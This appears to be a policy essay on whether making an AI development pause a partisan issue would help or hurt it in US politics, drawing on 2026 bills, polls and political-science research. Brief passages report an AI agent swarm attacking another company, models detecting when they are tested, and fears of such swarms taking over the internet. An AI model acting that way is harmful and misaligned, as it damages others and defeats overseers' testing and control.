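# Would Partisan Polarization of AI Risk Help or Hurt Demands for a Pause?

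## What a pause would require and where the US parties stand

An AI pause is a halt to building AI systems more capable than today's, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. People who campaign for one fear that developers will soon build systems they cannot control, and that this could lead to harm as severe as human extinction. In the United States, a binding halt would have to come from Congress, the president or a treaty, and so would depend on politicians who are nearly all Democrats or Republicans. Some campaigners want one of the two parties to adopt their demand as its own, while others think this would be the surest way to lose.

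### A pause and the demands that resemble it

Enforcing this definition would require someone to decide what counts as more capable than today's systems before such a system exists, which in practice probably means limiting an input, such as the computing power used in training. The authority in charge would need the power to forbid training as well as sale, because a company can use a model internally without releasing it. It would also need inspectors with access to the companies, and a date or a test for lifting the pause. Since a US law mostly binds US companies, supporters of a pause would also need to answer the objection that Chinese developers would carry on.

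*Pacing* means slowing the rate at which AI systems become more capable, without stopping. The heads of several leading AI companies asked for this in September 2026, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, distinguished it from a pause. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," he wrote in a post that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reproduced in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whose views are much closer to the campaigners' than Altman's are, thought pacing was too little. He warned that it would not adequately limit the long-term risk, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and he found the argument for forgoing the technology in its present form very strong.

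A *data center moratorium* is a local, state or national stop on building the facilities that run AI. Its supporters are often concerned about electricity prices, water or land use, and might object to the same building whatever it was used for. A video on the page of *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) discussed one example, New York Governor Kathy Hochul's one-year ban on AI construction. Such a ban can slow the growth of computing power, but developers can still train stronger models in existing data centers. In Washington, "moratorium" can also mean nearly the opposite, a freeze on state AI lawmaking that would let the industry build. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium of this second kind from a budget package, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

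*Ordinary safety regulation* covers the rules that developers must follow while they go on building. The original FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, is typical. Its requirements for the largest developers include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23, also belongs in this category despite its name. It would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The government could then restrict a risky model, as Baeza Garcia reported, but the bill would not require anyone to stop building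 new ones.

The supporters of all these measures do not form a single movement, as a campaign in Colorado shows. Hashim and colleagues reported that in September 2026 a political action committee with funding from President Donald Trump was attacking a Democrat there for supporting data centers. That same month Trump denounced a conspiracy "against AI and Data Centers". The committee's strategists presumably thought data centers were unpopular in Colorado, and they may well have been right. But Trump rejects any slowing of AI, and a voter persuaded by the attack has expressed no view about a pause.

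### Polarization and salience

*Partisan polarization* is the process by which the two parties' leaders, and then their voters, come to hold opposed positions on an issue. Voters can take years to follow their leaders. Polarization among leaders is visible in speeches, bill sponsorship and roll-call votes, but among voters it shows up only when Democrats and Republicans start giving different answers to the same survey question.

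On AI, party leaders have moved before their voters. In a September 2026 poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 17% of Trump voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, the same share as among people who had voted for his Democratic opponent, Kamala Harris. The poll is good evidence that the two electorates started from the same place. But Politico published it on September 16, only two days after Trump had called the idea a hoax, so it is poor evidence of where his voters would end up once his position had reached them.

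*Salience* is how much an issue matters to voters when they choose, not which side they take. AI's salience was low. The pollster David Shor ranked it 22nd among voters' most important issues that September, about level with crime. A large majority can agree that something is dangerous and still vote on the price of groceries, so Democrats kept affordability at the center of their campaign for Congress. A politician who ignores public worry about AI may therefore lose no votes, even when the worry is real and both parties' voters share it.

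### The exchange of September 2026

The lab leaders' calls followed a July 2026 hack in which a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He cited that attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors as reasons, according to ABC News, in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet".

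Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, replied that Amodei was right. Altman also agreed and added that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. On September 13, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, cited the warnings as a reason to legislate in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wrote that he had been hearing about an existential threat for years and was not sure all his colleagues had. He liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring them at every company.

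Trump answered on Monday, September 14, posting that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He wrote that "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He said the one guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which the country already had. He also suggested, ABC News reported, that the people asking for guardrails had earlier warned about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. That remark may matter more than the insults, because it encouraged his voters to group AI risk with an issue on which they already know their side.

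His allies took a different position. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them, and said that making regulation a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail. Vice President JD Vance said that anyone who thinks he is building Frankenstein should stop, and should not ask the government for rules. Neither called the danger imaginary. Their position allows companies to slow down or even pause voluntarily, but leaves no room for a law requiring them to do so.

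Leaders were split within the Republican party as well as between the parties. Some Republican candidates moved further from the president's position. Mike Rogers, who was running for the Senate, said "we must slow down development of AI", and Senator Susan Collins of Maine, who lost her seat in November, asked for a balance between AI's promise and its risks. Hashim and colleagues also list Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, alongside former President Barack Obama and Senator Bernie Sanders, as urging their own parties to make AI a higher priority.

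On September 29 the White House announced an Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). Executives who signed it promised company-run safeguards, external audits and board oversight. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) points out that the accord rests on corporate commitments and creates no regulator in law. Still, the administration has been stricter in practice than the president's posts suggest. It temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and by December the newsletter Transformer was describing approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach.

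### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, reports that they had 260 House seats by December 4, the largest majority for either party since the 1990 elections. Republicans had 173, the same number Curran (2026) reported in late November in *Democrats Secure Largest House Majority of 21st Century*, and two races were still uncalled.

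Democrat Mary Peltola won the last Senate race, in Alaska, on November 17, giving Democrats 56 seats, counting two senators who caucus with them but don't belong to the party (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). Republicans will hold the other 44 (The National, *US midterms 2026*, 2026). The new Senate will sit in the 120th Congress, which convenes in January 2027. Until then, Republicans still control both chambers.

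Trump keeps the veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them. Passing a bill in the first place takes fewer votes. In the House, Democrats could lose the votes of 42 of their own members and still pass one. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to advance because of the filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus. Budget measures follow easier rules in the Senate, but the president can veto those too.

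The majority still gives Democrats control of what reaches the floor, and Franzen also mentions its use in investigations, spending negotiations and blocking presidential nominees. But the Democrats who won ran in states as different as Kansas and Maine, and Franzen finds no single Democratic mandate on AI.

### Three proposals, none of them law

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI (the most capable models). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

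| Proposal | Sponsors | Distinctive feature | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; limits on how fast capabilities grow | House discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | A license for each advanced model before release | Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | No binding federal safety standards | House bill |

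All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it establish a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

None of them is a pause, either, though the SAFE AI Act comes closest. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as enough power to ban fully automated AI research. In principle, an official could create something like a pause by setting the permitted growth at zero, but the sponsors have not presented the act that way. When they released an outline on November 19, Beyer spoke of "responsible AI innovation", and Maloy, who represents Utah, praised clear rules, an outside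 check on the companies' work and room for states to act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the act would also take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three. But in July, the first FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had a Republican lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte of California, and its five original cosponsors included Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version would have replaced differing state rules with a single national standard. Trahan's revision lets stronger state laws stand. Obernolte has not signed on to it, though Trahan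 has said they are still talking.

That could be polarization under way, but it could as easily be a disagreement about state power of a kind Congress had before any of its members worried about AI. One bill is too little evidence to tell which. No Republican senator sponsors any of the three bills. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

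### The disagreement among campaigners

Campaigners for a pause draw incompatible lessons from this. Some want a *party home*, meaning a major party that would treat the cause as its own and spend money, candidates and legislative time on it, because an issue ranked 22nd gets none of these by default. Others want no party involved. They argue that the missing votes are Republican, and that a Democratic label would put those votes out of reach, as they believe happened with climate change. A third group would recruit from the edges of both parties, including people like Sanders and Bannon, to form a *transpartisan coalition* whose members back the same policy for different reasons and keep their other beliefs. The choice depends largely on whether so large a demand can get a hearing in Congress without a party behind it, and whether it could still win Republican votes if a party adopted it.

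## The case for giving the pause demand a party

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Their unease has so far produced no federal law to slow it, and does not seem very deep. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 42% of respondents viewed AI favorably and 51% unfavorably in September. By early October the figures were 46% and 45%, even though several industry leaders had just called for a slowdown.

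Campaigners who want a party to adopt the pause demand start from the fact that few people choose candidates based on AI. Legislators therefore have little to fear from ignoring the issue, and pressure to act would have to come from their party's leaders.

People concerned about AI have argued in online forums for years over whether a pause should become one party's cause. Those in favor point out that much major policy came from one party's efforts. They add that a faction out of power can still win small changes inside government agencies and raise money for work outside them. They think both parties can safely ignore a proposal that has mild support in each.

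### How a party turns a demand into a bill

Members of Congress introduce well over ten thousand bills in each two-year term, and only a few hundred become law. A pause bill from a single sympathetic member would probably never get out of committee. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, largely decides which bills get a hearing and which come up for amendment and a vote. If the majority party had adopted the pause, colleagues and donors would press the chair to move the bill. A hearing would also have AI company executives answering questions about the pause on camera.

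Someone then has to turn the limits, the inspections and the conditions for lifting a pause into legal text. A campaign group can supply a first draft, but committee staff and Congress's own lawyers have to fit it into existing law and bargain over it with other committees, and the staff spend their time on the chair's priorities.

After that, the bill needs time on the floor. The majority's leaders control the House schedule and, through the Rules Committee, the terms of debate. Members can force a vote against their leaders' wishes if 218 sign a petition, but some of those signatures must come from the majority party. Those signers would be defying the people who hand out committee seats. In the Senate, the majority leader normally chooses which bills to call up.

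Party loyalty probably helps most when Congress votes. Few members have settled views on limits to AI training, so they tend to follow their party leaders. Leaders count votes in advance and can offer help with a member's own bill in return for support. Without a party, campaigners would have to win over a House majority more or less one representative at a time. Leaders can also attach a measure to a spending or defense bill that President Trump needs, so that he couldn't veto the measure without losing the rest of the bill.

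Money affects who is willing to take any of these steps. In September 2026, strategists in three of the most competitive House races told Democratic candidates to avoid talking about AI regulation, for fear that technology groups would spend heavily against them (Goddard, 2026, *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate*, quoting Politico). A candidate acting alone has good reason to take that advice, but a party can promise to spend in reply. By late October, Democrats were buying $4 million of advertising about AI against Republicans in four swing House districts (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*), which is a small sum for four competitive races.

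Party money also has a drawback that campaigners may overlook. Grossmann (2026), in *Legislators are raising money instead of making policy*, presents research by the political scientist Michael Kistner, who found that raising money for the party helps legislators rise in its leadership but does not help them achieve their policy goals, and leaves them less time to make policy. A pause campaign that used money to win a party's support might therefore strengthen allies who are too busy fundraising to write the bill.

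The Republican tax cuts of 1981 show how a party can adopt a movement's demand and then enact it. Political scientist Patrick Egan's *Partisan Priorities* (2013) describes how anti-tax activists became Republican allies in the 1970s, when the party still cared more about balanced budgets. In 1977 two Republicans, Representative Jack Kemp and Senator William Roth, proposed cutting tax rates by about 30 percent, and few people expected their bill to pass. Republicans then won the presidency and the Senate in 1980, and the proposal became the centerpiece of Ronald Reagan's tax cuts the following year. Democrats still held the House, so Reagan needed some of their votes. He got them even though the tax cuts had become a Republican cause, but the two parties were much less polarized then.

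Forum participants usually reply that half the population is not enough. Some call that level of support dangerous because it would make the people working on the problem feel successful without being enough to pass the laws they need. They also fear that activists would come to depend on the conflict and lose interest in ending it, as they believe happened to environmentalists.

Senate vote counts partly support the case for giving the pause demand a party. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 without a Republican vote, but they used a budget procedure that probably could not be used to halt AI training. Even with a united Democratic caucus, an ordinary bill would need four Republican senators to advance and 11 to override a veto. Still, the party's backing would reduce the number of senators a campaign had to win over for an override from 67 to 11.

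### What it means to own an issue

When a party sticks with a cause for decades, voters come to connect the two. Political scientists call this *issue ownership*, the public's lasting association of an issue with one party, or its belief that this party handles the issue better. The British scholars Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie introduced the term in 1983 and used it in both senses.

Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, used issue ownership to explain what candidates choose to talk about. He argued that campaigns largely determine which problems voters have in mind when they choose a candidate. A candidate whose party has the better reputation on taxes gains by getting voters to think about taxes, without having to change anyone's opinion on them. Egan notes that the evidence that campaigns work this way is mixed, because other researchers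 have found candidates from both parties converging on the issues voters already care about.

Party backing appeals to pause campaigners because it could keep AI risk in public view. A party that made AI risk its issue would have a reason to talk about it between elections and between accidents. A small movement lacks the resources to do that for long and can't count on journalists to do it.

Voters may associate a party with an issue without trusting it to handle that issue. Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch (2012), in *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership*, measured association and perceived competence separately around Belgium's 2009 elections. They asked respondents which party came to mind spontaneously when they thought about an issue, whether or not they liked its position. They also asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how suited each party was to deal with the issue. In an online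 panel of 6,624 Flemish voters, 95% associated the environment with the Greens, but only 59% gave the Greens the top score for competence, alone or tied with another party.

The researchers then compared these answers with how people had voted, controlling for how much they liked each party's ideas and how close they were to it on a left–right scale. Voters were somewhat more likely to choose a party they considered competent, regardless of how important they thought the issue was. Association made a difference only among voters who rated the issue at least moderately important, and it changed their probability of voting for a party by no more than a few percentage points. The online panel did not represent all Flemish voters, but Walgrave and his colleagues found the same pattern for association in a representative survey of Flanders and Wallonia.

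If American voters behave similarly, a party that became known for AI risk now would gain almost nothing from it, because AI matters so little to how they vote. Its leaders would first have to make the issue matter to voters, or else build a reputation that might win votes years later. Voters associated the Flemish Greens with an issue about as strongly as they can associate any party with one, and the Greens were still a small party.

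So far neither US party owns AI as an issue. Navigator Research found that 32% trusted Democrats more on it and 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans, while 44% trusted neither or were unsure, compared with only 20% on immigration. Two September polls put different parties ahead. Republicans led 42% to 40%, within the margin of error, in a New York Times/Siena poll reported in Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). Two weeks later, Democrats led 42% to 29% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). All three pollsters asked about trust or competence, so their results do not show which party people think of first when they hear about AI. But such unsettled results suggest that either party could still win the issue if it worked for it.

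### What parties do with the issues they own

Egan's book is the best evidence on whether that work would lead to legislation. Over four decades, national pollsters asked more than 6,000 questions about which party would better handle some issue, and Egan used thousands of them to estimate which party owned each issue in each decade. Ownership was very stable, with each party still owning most of the issues it had owned in the 1970s.

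He then tested three explanations for it. Voters might credit a party because they like its policies, because conditions improve when it governs, or because it gives the issue priority. The first explanation did not hold up, since the typical voter had been more likely to agree with Republicans on jobs and with Democrats on foreign policy, even though the other party had the stronger reputation on each issue. The second did not hold up either, since national conditions on a party's own issues did not detectably improve while it was in power.

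Egan found that a party's priorities explain which issues it owns. In surveys going back forty years, both party elites and ordinary party voters ranked the issues their party owned above others. Once in power, each party also passed major laws and spent federal money on the issues it owned.

This is close to what pause campaigners are asking for. They need a majority that will spend scarce legislative time on AI when nothing forces it to, and parties evidently do that for their own issues. But the finding about conditions should worry them. Anti-tax activists get what they want when a tax cut becomes law, whereas a law that halts AI training achieves little unless inspectors can detect a hidden training run. Egan's evidence gives no reason to expect the party that owns an issue to be better at ensuring this than its rival.

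Egan also found that owning parties respond less to shifts in public opinion, because their activists are especially rigid on the issues they care about most. In an April 2012 CNN survey, 72% of Americans wanted people earning $1 million or more to pay at least 30% of their income in tax. House Republicans had just passed a budget plan that would cut the top income tax rate from 35% to 25%. All but six of the 242 House Republicans had signed a pledge against raising income tax rates, devised by the activist Grover Norquist in the 1980s. Senator Richard Lugar of Indiana had not signed it. That May, after the anti-tax Club for Growth spent an estimated $1.7 million against him, he lost his primary to a challenger who had signed.

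Egan regards this as a distortion of democracy, and for most purposes it is, but a pause campaigner might find it useful. Public opinion of AI improved noticeably within a month in the autumn of 2026, and a party that followed the polls would have softened its position just as quickly. A party that owned the issue would be more likely to hold firm through a quiet year. It would also be more likely to hold firm when it was wrong, by refusing to lift a pause whose conditions the companies had met or by rejecting a weaker measure that could have passed. Labor unions rejected such a measure in the mid-1970s, when they helped defeat a national health insurance plan that fell short of universal coverage, even though Senator Edward Kennedy had cosponsored it, and Democrats did not get a law on that scale until 2010.

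These findings may also apply less well to a pause, because Egan studied what he calls *consensus issues*, such as clean air or good schools, where Americans of all ideologies share the goal and agree that the federal government should pursue it. He expected ownership to matter much less for abortion or guns, where people disagree about the goal itself. Nearly everyone surely wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, but stopping development is one disputed way to do that, and about half the public likes AI. A party could therefore come to own "AI safety" in Egan's sense, and gain votes from it, without proposing a pause.

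### What a movement has to offer in return

Egan's account doesn't explain how a cause becomes a party's priority. Schlozman (2015), in *When Movements Anchor Parties*, compares two movements that won a lasting place inside a party with three that failed to. He calls the successful ones *anchoring groups*. They stop acting independently and supply the party with votes, money and access to their networks. In return, they help set its priorities for decades.

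Organized labor allied itself with the Democrats in the 1930s. The Democratic senator Robert Wagner wrote the 1935 law that guaranteed most workers the right to bargain collectively, and the following year a new union organization, Labor's Non-Partisan League, spent millions to reelect Franklin Roosevelt. By 1944 the union leader Sidney Hillman had enough influence to block a candidate for the vice-presidential nomination. The Christian right followed a similar course with the Republicans from 1980, when groups such as Jerry Falwell's Moral Majority set out to mobilize evangelical voters for Reagan. In surveys from the 1970s, Republicans had favored fewer restrictions on abortion than Democrats did. A determined movement can evidently change a party's position, so party leaders' current views on AI may not be permanent.

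The movements that failed were the abolitionists after the Civil War, the Populists of the 1890s and the antiwar movement of the 1960s and 1970s. Many antiwar activists later rose to senior positions in the Democratic Party. But Schlozman told Engler and Engler, in *How to Take Over a Political Party*, that these activists brought no organized movement with them, so nobody inside the party kept up the pressure. Campaigners who hope to place sympathetic experts in congressional offices may face the same problem.

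Schlozman argues that a party admits a movement only when the party's pragmatists believe they can keep winning elections with the movement inside. The movement has to show that it can deliver votes, or the money, volunteers and networks that produce votes. Much of the bargaining is done by brokers, his term for midlevel people with ties to both sides who can find policies and candidates acceptable to each. Movements also have to make large concessions. In the late 1940s labor expelled its Communist-led unions, which contained some of its most dedicated organizers, and the Christian right had to accept second place behind economic conservatives for a long time.

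The pause movement does not yet have much to offer a party. It has far fewer members than the unions or the evangelical churches, and few Americans seem ready to decide their vote on AI alone. It may have more to offer in donations and in technical experts who could staff a new agency. In return, the party's pragmatists would probably ask it to talk less about extinction and settle for pacing. Accepting pacing would mean giving up the pause itself, whereas labor could give up its Communists and still get collective bargaining.

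Schlozman told Engler and Engler that allying with one party suits movements that want to shift the balance of power in the country, but that a group seeking to change "some sliver of policy" should work with both parties, as drug companies do. A pause is hard to classify because it would take a single statute but would stop an industry with enormous investment behind it. Schlozman also conceded that supporters of same-sex marriage won by changing the culture, and that he might have advised them badly.

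The sociologist Frances Fox Piven rejects the bargain. In Commons Library's *Should we disrupt the Democratic Party or try to take it over?* she argues that politicians ignore groups that support them quietly and make concessions when a movement threatens to split their coalition. Her examples are strikes, boycotts and sit-ins, in which people stop something from working by refusing to cooperate. Pause campaigners mostly lack that power, although AI company employees might have it.

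### Whether a party would keep the pause

Even a successful bargain might not produce a pause, because a party can take up public anger at AI companies without demanding one. *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) gives some grounds for this fear. Winsor interviewed five Democratic pollsters and strategists, who all wanted the party to be more aggressive, but in the published interviews none of them asked for a halt to building more capable systems. Adam Carlson of the polling firm Zenith Research said, "Democrats are blowing this. The public is on our side." Ryan O'Donnell of Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, called AI "such a vacuum the Democrats need to fill". Alyssa Cass, a consultant, wanted to take on the "AI oligarchs" over children's minds, electricity bills and jobs.

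The New Republic's *Americans Hate AI. Will the Democrats Join Them?* made a similar appeal in November 2025, citing that month's elections as proof that the subject wins votes. In Virginia, John McAuliff had taken a Republican seat in the House of Delegates by campaigning almost entirely against data centers, and in Georgia two Democrats had won seats on the commission that regulates utilities with about 60 percent of the vote. The article also warned about job losses, a stock market bubble and a taxpayer bailout of AI companies. A Democratic majority could act on all of these complaints while the companies kept training stronger models. The party's interest has grown since then. In October 2026, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Democrats were already trying out the backlash as a theme for the presidential race.

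The movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan is a worrying precedent. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas collected 5,398 surveys from demonstrators between 2007 and 2009 and interviewed the movement's leaders for *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011). They found that Democrats, many of whom had joined out of hostility to the Republicans, left the protests once their party was winning elections. The Democratic share of participants fell from 37% in January 2009, the month Barack Obama took office, to 19% that November, according to Truthdig's *Democrats Abandon the Anti-War Movement*. Both wars were still going on, and Obama had sent more troops to Afghanistan. The activists who remained formed smaller and more radical coalitions.

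In *Social Movements in a Polarized America*, the closing chapter of their 2015 book, Heaney and Rojas attribute the collapse to the separate choices of thousands of people who were more loyal to the party than to the movement. Many turned to other causes, such as health care, and no betrayal by party leaders was needed. Exhaustion and the financial crisis also hurt the movement, but those two causes alone would not explain why Democrats left disproportionately. Opposition to AI companies could shrink in the same way if many of the people who now express it are motivated mainly by dislike of Trump, and a Democrat succeeds him in 2029.

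Supporters of a party home can answer that labor and the Christian right did not disappear when their parties won. Both had their own organizations, which could withhold money and volunteers from politicians who disappointed them. Norquist's anti-tax pledge applied similar pressure by committing each signer to a specific promise that outsiders could check, and politicians like Lugar who kept their distance from it risked a well-funded primary challenge. Pause campaigners could write a pledge too, and define the halt strictly enough that a vote for cheaper electricity would not satisfy it. But Norquist's signers only had to oppose tax increases, which even a minority party can often block. A pause pledge would require its signers to vote for a new law, which could fail even if they all kept their word.

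## The case for keeping AI risk out of party conflict

If one party adopted the demand for a pause, its opponents would have a reason to reject it. Republicans lost heavily in November 2026 but kept enough Senate seats to filibuster a bill, sustain a veto or reject a treaty. If opposing AI restraint became part of Republican identity, they would block a pause even after a Democratic landslide. If one passed anyway, the next Republican president could decline to enforce it.

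Campaigners who want no party involved also argue that a cause with supporters in both parties can still choose one later, whereas a cause that one party has rejected may need decades to win that party back. Egan's finding that each party kept most of its issues for forty years supports this argument, as do experiments in which voters adopt a position once they learn it is their party's. But the argument assumes there is time to wait, and anyone who shares Amodei's fear of a disaster within a year would gain little from being able to choose a party in the 2030s.

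Voters have not yet split by party over the danger of AI. In a poll cited in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. They may disagree more about what to do. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes Politico's September poll, in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents disagreed about whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially likely to put the American lead first. So Republicans are probably less likely to support a pause than to worry about AI.

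### Specialists and open conflict

Some who favor this position borrow a framework from *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. They argue that a few agencies, committees and interest groups control most issues most of the time. These specialists treat their subject as technical, and policy changes in small steps. Occasionally a disaster, a new portrayal in the media or a social movement brings the issue to the attention of the president and Congress as a whole, and policy can then change suddenly.

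People who want to keep AI safety from being politicized would rather leave it to specialists. They fear that in an open political fight, ideology would decide policy and a hostile party could dismantle existing rules. They suggest describing the risk as a technical problem that threatens everyone, and avoiding familiar quarrels such as Silicon Valley against Washington. They would stay on neutral terms with the field of AI ethics, which studies problems such as biased models and which many conservatives associate with the left. They also suggest that AI companies report accidents to a confidential database like the one US aviation uses, so that experts advising either party have the same facts. Experts would brief both parties every year and give journalists of different leanings early access to their findings. Their model is the effort to protect the ozone layer, where the evidence was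 hard to dispute and industry helped work out the solution.

These measures seem well suited to safety regulation, but Baumgartner and Jones's framework fits a pause campaign poorly. In that framework, specialists make small adjustments, while sudden, large changes such as a pause usually come from open conflict. One of the book's main cases is nuclear power, which a friendly circle of officials and companies promoted in the 1950s. Critics in much the same position as today's pause campaigners later took their fight to the courts, the states and other parts of Congress. By the end of the 1970s, utilities had stopped ordering new reactors, partly because of rising costs.

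The same advocates concede that polarization does not prevent all agreement between the parties. Even on guns, majorities in both parties want to keep weapons from people under domestic violence restraining orders. Polarization therefore does more harm to campaigns that need broader support, and a pause needs broader support than almost any other AI policy.

### Campaigning for one cause only

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, is about how campaigners behave in public. It describes a hypothetical astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035 but keeps posting about zoning reform. Her audience would start to wonder whether the asteroid was real.

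The essay accepts that AI safety has to be political, since it involves asking governments to regulate computing power and sign treaties with rivals, and calls this "load-bearing" politics. It calls opinions on immigration, the Middle East or housing "hobby politics" and argues that each one reduces the whole movement's credibility with people who disagree. The essay proposes three rules. Safety organizations should take no position on other issues and endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety. Individuals with more public roles should keep their other causes more private. The movement should also cultivate champions on both left and right, because a universal message alone won't protect it.

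Climate change is the essay's evidence for that last point. Its campaigners also had a universal message, but companies that stood to lose money spent decades portraying it as a left-wing cause. The proposed solutions also resembled what the left already wanted. Activists then took up other left-wing causes, which confirmed skeptical Republicans' suspicions. Jeffrey Heninger's history of US environmentalism likewise treats the partisan split as avoidable. But if industry money and the solutions themselves caused so much of the split, it is hard to know how much activists' silence on other subjects would have helped, and the essay doesn't try to measure it. Trump linked AI risk to climate change in September without relying on safety researchers' views on unrelated subjects such as zoning.

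One commenter on the essay argued that the left already opposed AI, and that safety-minded people who avoided the left had ended up working for the companies now racing each other. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which contradicts the movement's central belief, and that prominent Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis were seriously worried. Another commenter cited Richard Stallman, the free software campaigner, who posts about dozens of subjects yet clearly takes climate change seriously. The author thought Stallman had hurt his own causes by communicating poorly.

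A commenter also raised a harder problem for the three rules by suggesting that AI might end up separating nationalists from internationalists, and noted that prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are about evenly divided on climate action. The Politico poll is consistent with this. If Republicans object to a pause because they don't trust China to observe one, their objection is to the pause itself, and campaigners can't remove it by keeping quiet about housing.

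In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei blames polarization on the demands themselves. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and says it was clear even then that the issue would become "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked". He runs a company that a pause would stop, so he has an interest in this view. But if he is right, demanding a pause more tactfully would not prevent the backlash, because the demand itself provokes it.

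### Passing bills while few people watch

Another version of the strategy would avoid publicity altogether. It is based on Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias's argument, in Slow Boring's *The rise and importance of Secret Congress* (2021), that Congress passes bills across party lines *because* few people are paying attention.

Bazelon and Yglesias argue that elections make bipartisan deals harder on well-known issues. When a prominent bill passes with votes from both parties, the president gets much of the credit, which hurts the other party. Its members also face primary voters who would rather see them fight than compromise, so they vote against the bill even if they like the policy. Obscure bills carry little risk in a primary, which leaves members free to bargain over them. Bazelon and Yglesias cite research by the political scientist Frances Lee, who found that the parties in Congress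 move further apart on an issue when the president champions it.

Bazelon and Yglesias credit the "secret" Congress with a rewrite of federal school policy, a $305 billion transport act and, in Trump's first term, $35 billion for clean energy research that was not called a climate bill. In June 2021 the Senate passed a $250 billion bill on science and semiconductors with 68 votes. Stid later added several more laws to the list, including the 2021 infrastructure act and the Respect for Marriage Act. Bazelon and Yglesias recommend that advocates educate congressional staff and help interested members legislate, and they advise against mass campaigns that "demand" change.

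The evidence that obscurity helps bills pass is weaker than the list suggests. Most bills are obscure and still die, so obscurity can't be enough, and the infrastructure act passed even though it was front-page news for months. Causation may also run the other way, with issues becoming famous because the parties already disagree about them.

Most of these laws also spent money or confirmed an existing practice. The closest to a pause is a 2020 law that cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, but the main manufacturers had substitutes to sell and supported it. AI companies have no substitute for stronger models. Some of their leaders support pacing, so a pacing law might conceivably pass this way, but a company facing a full halt would publicize the proposal widely.

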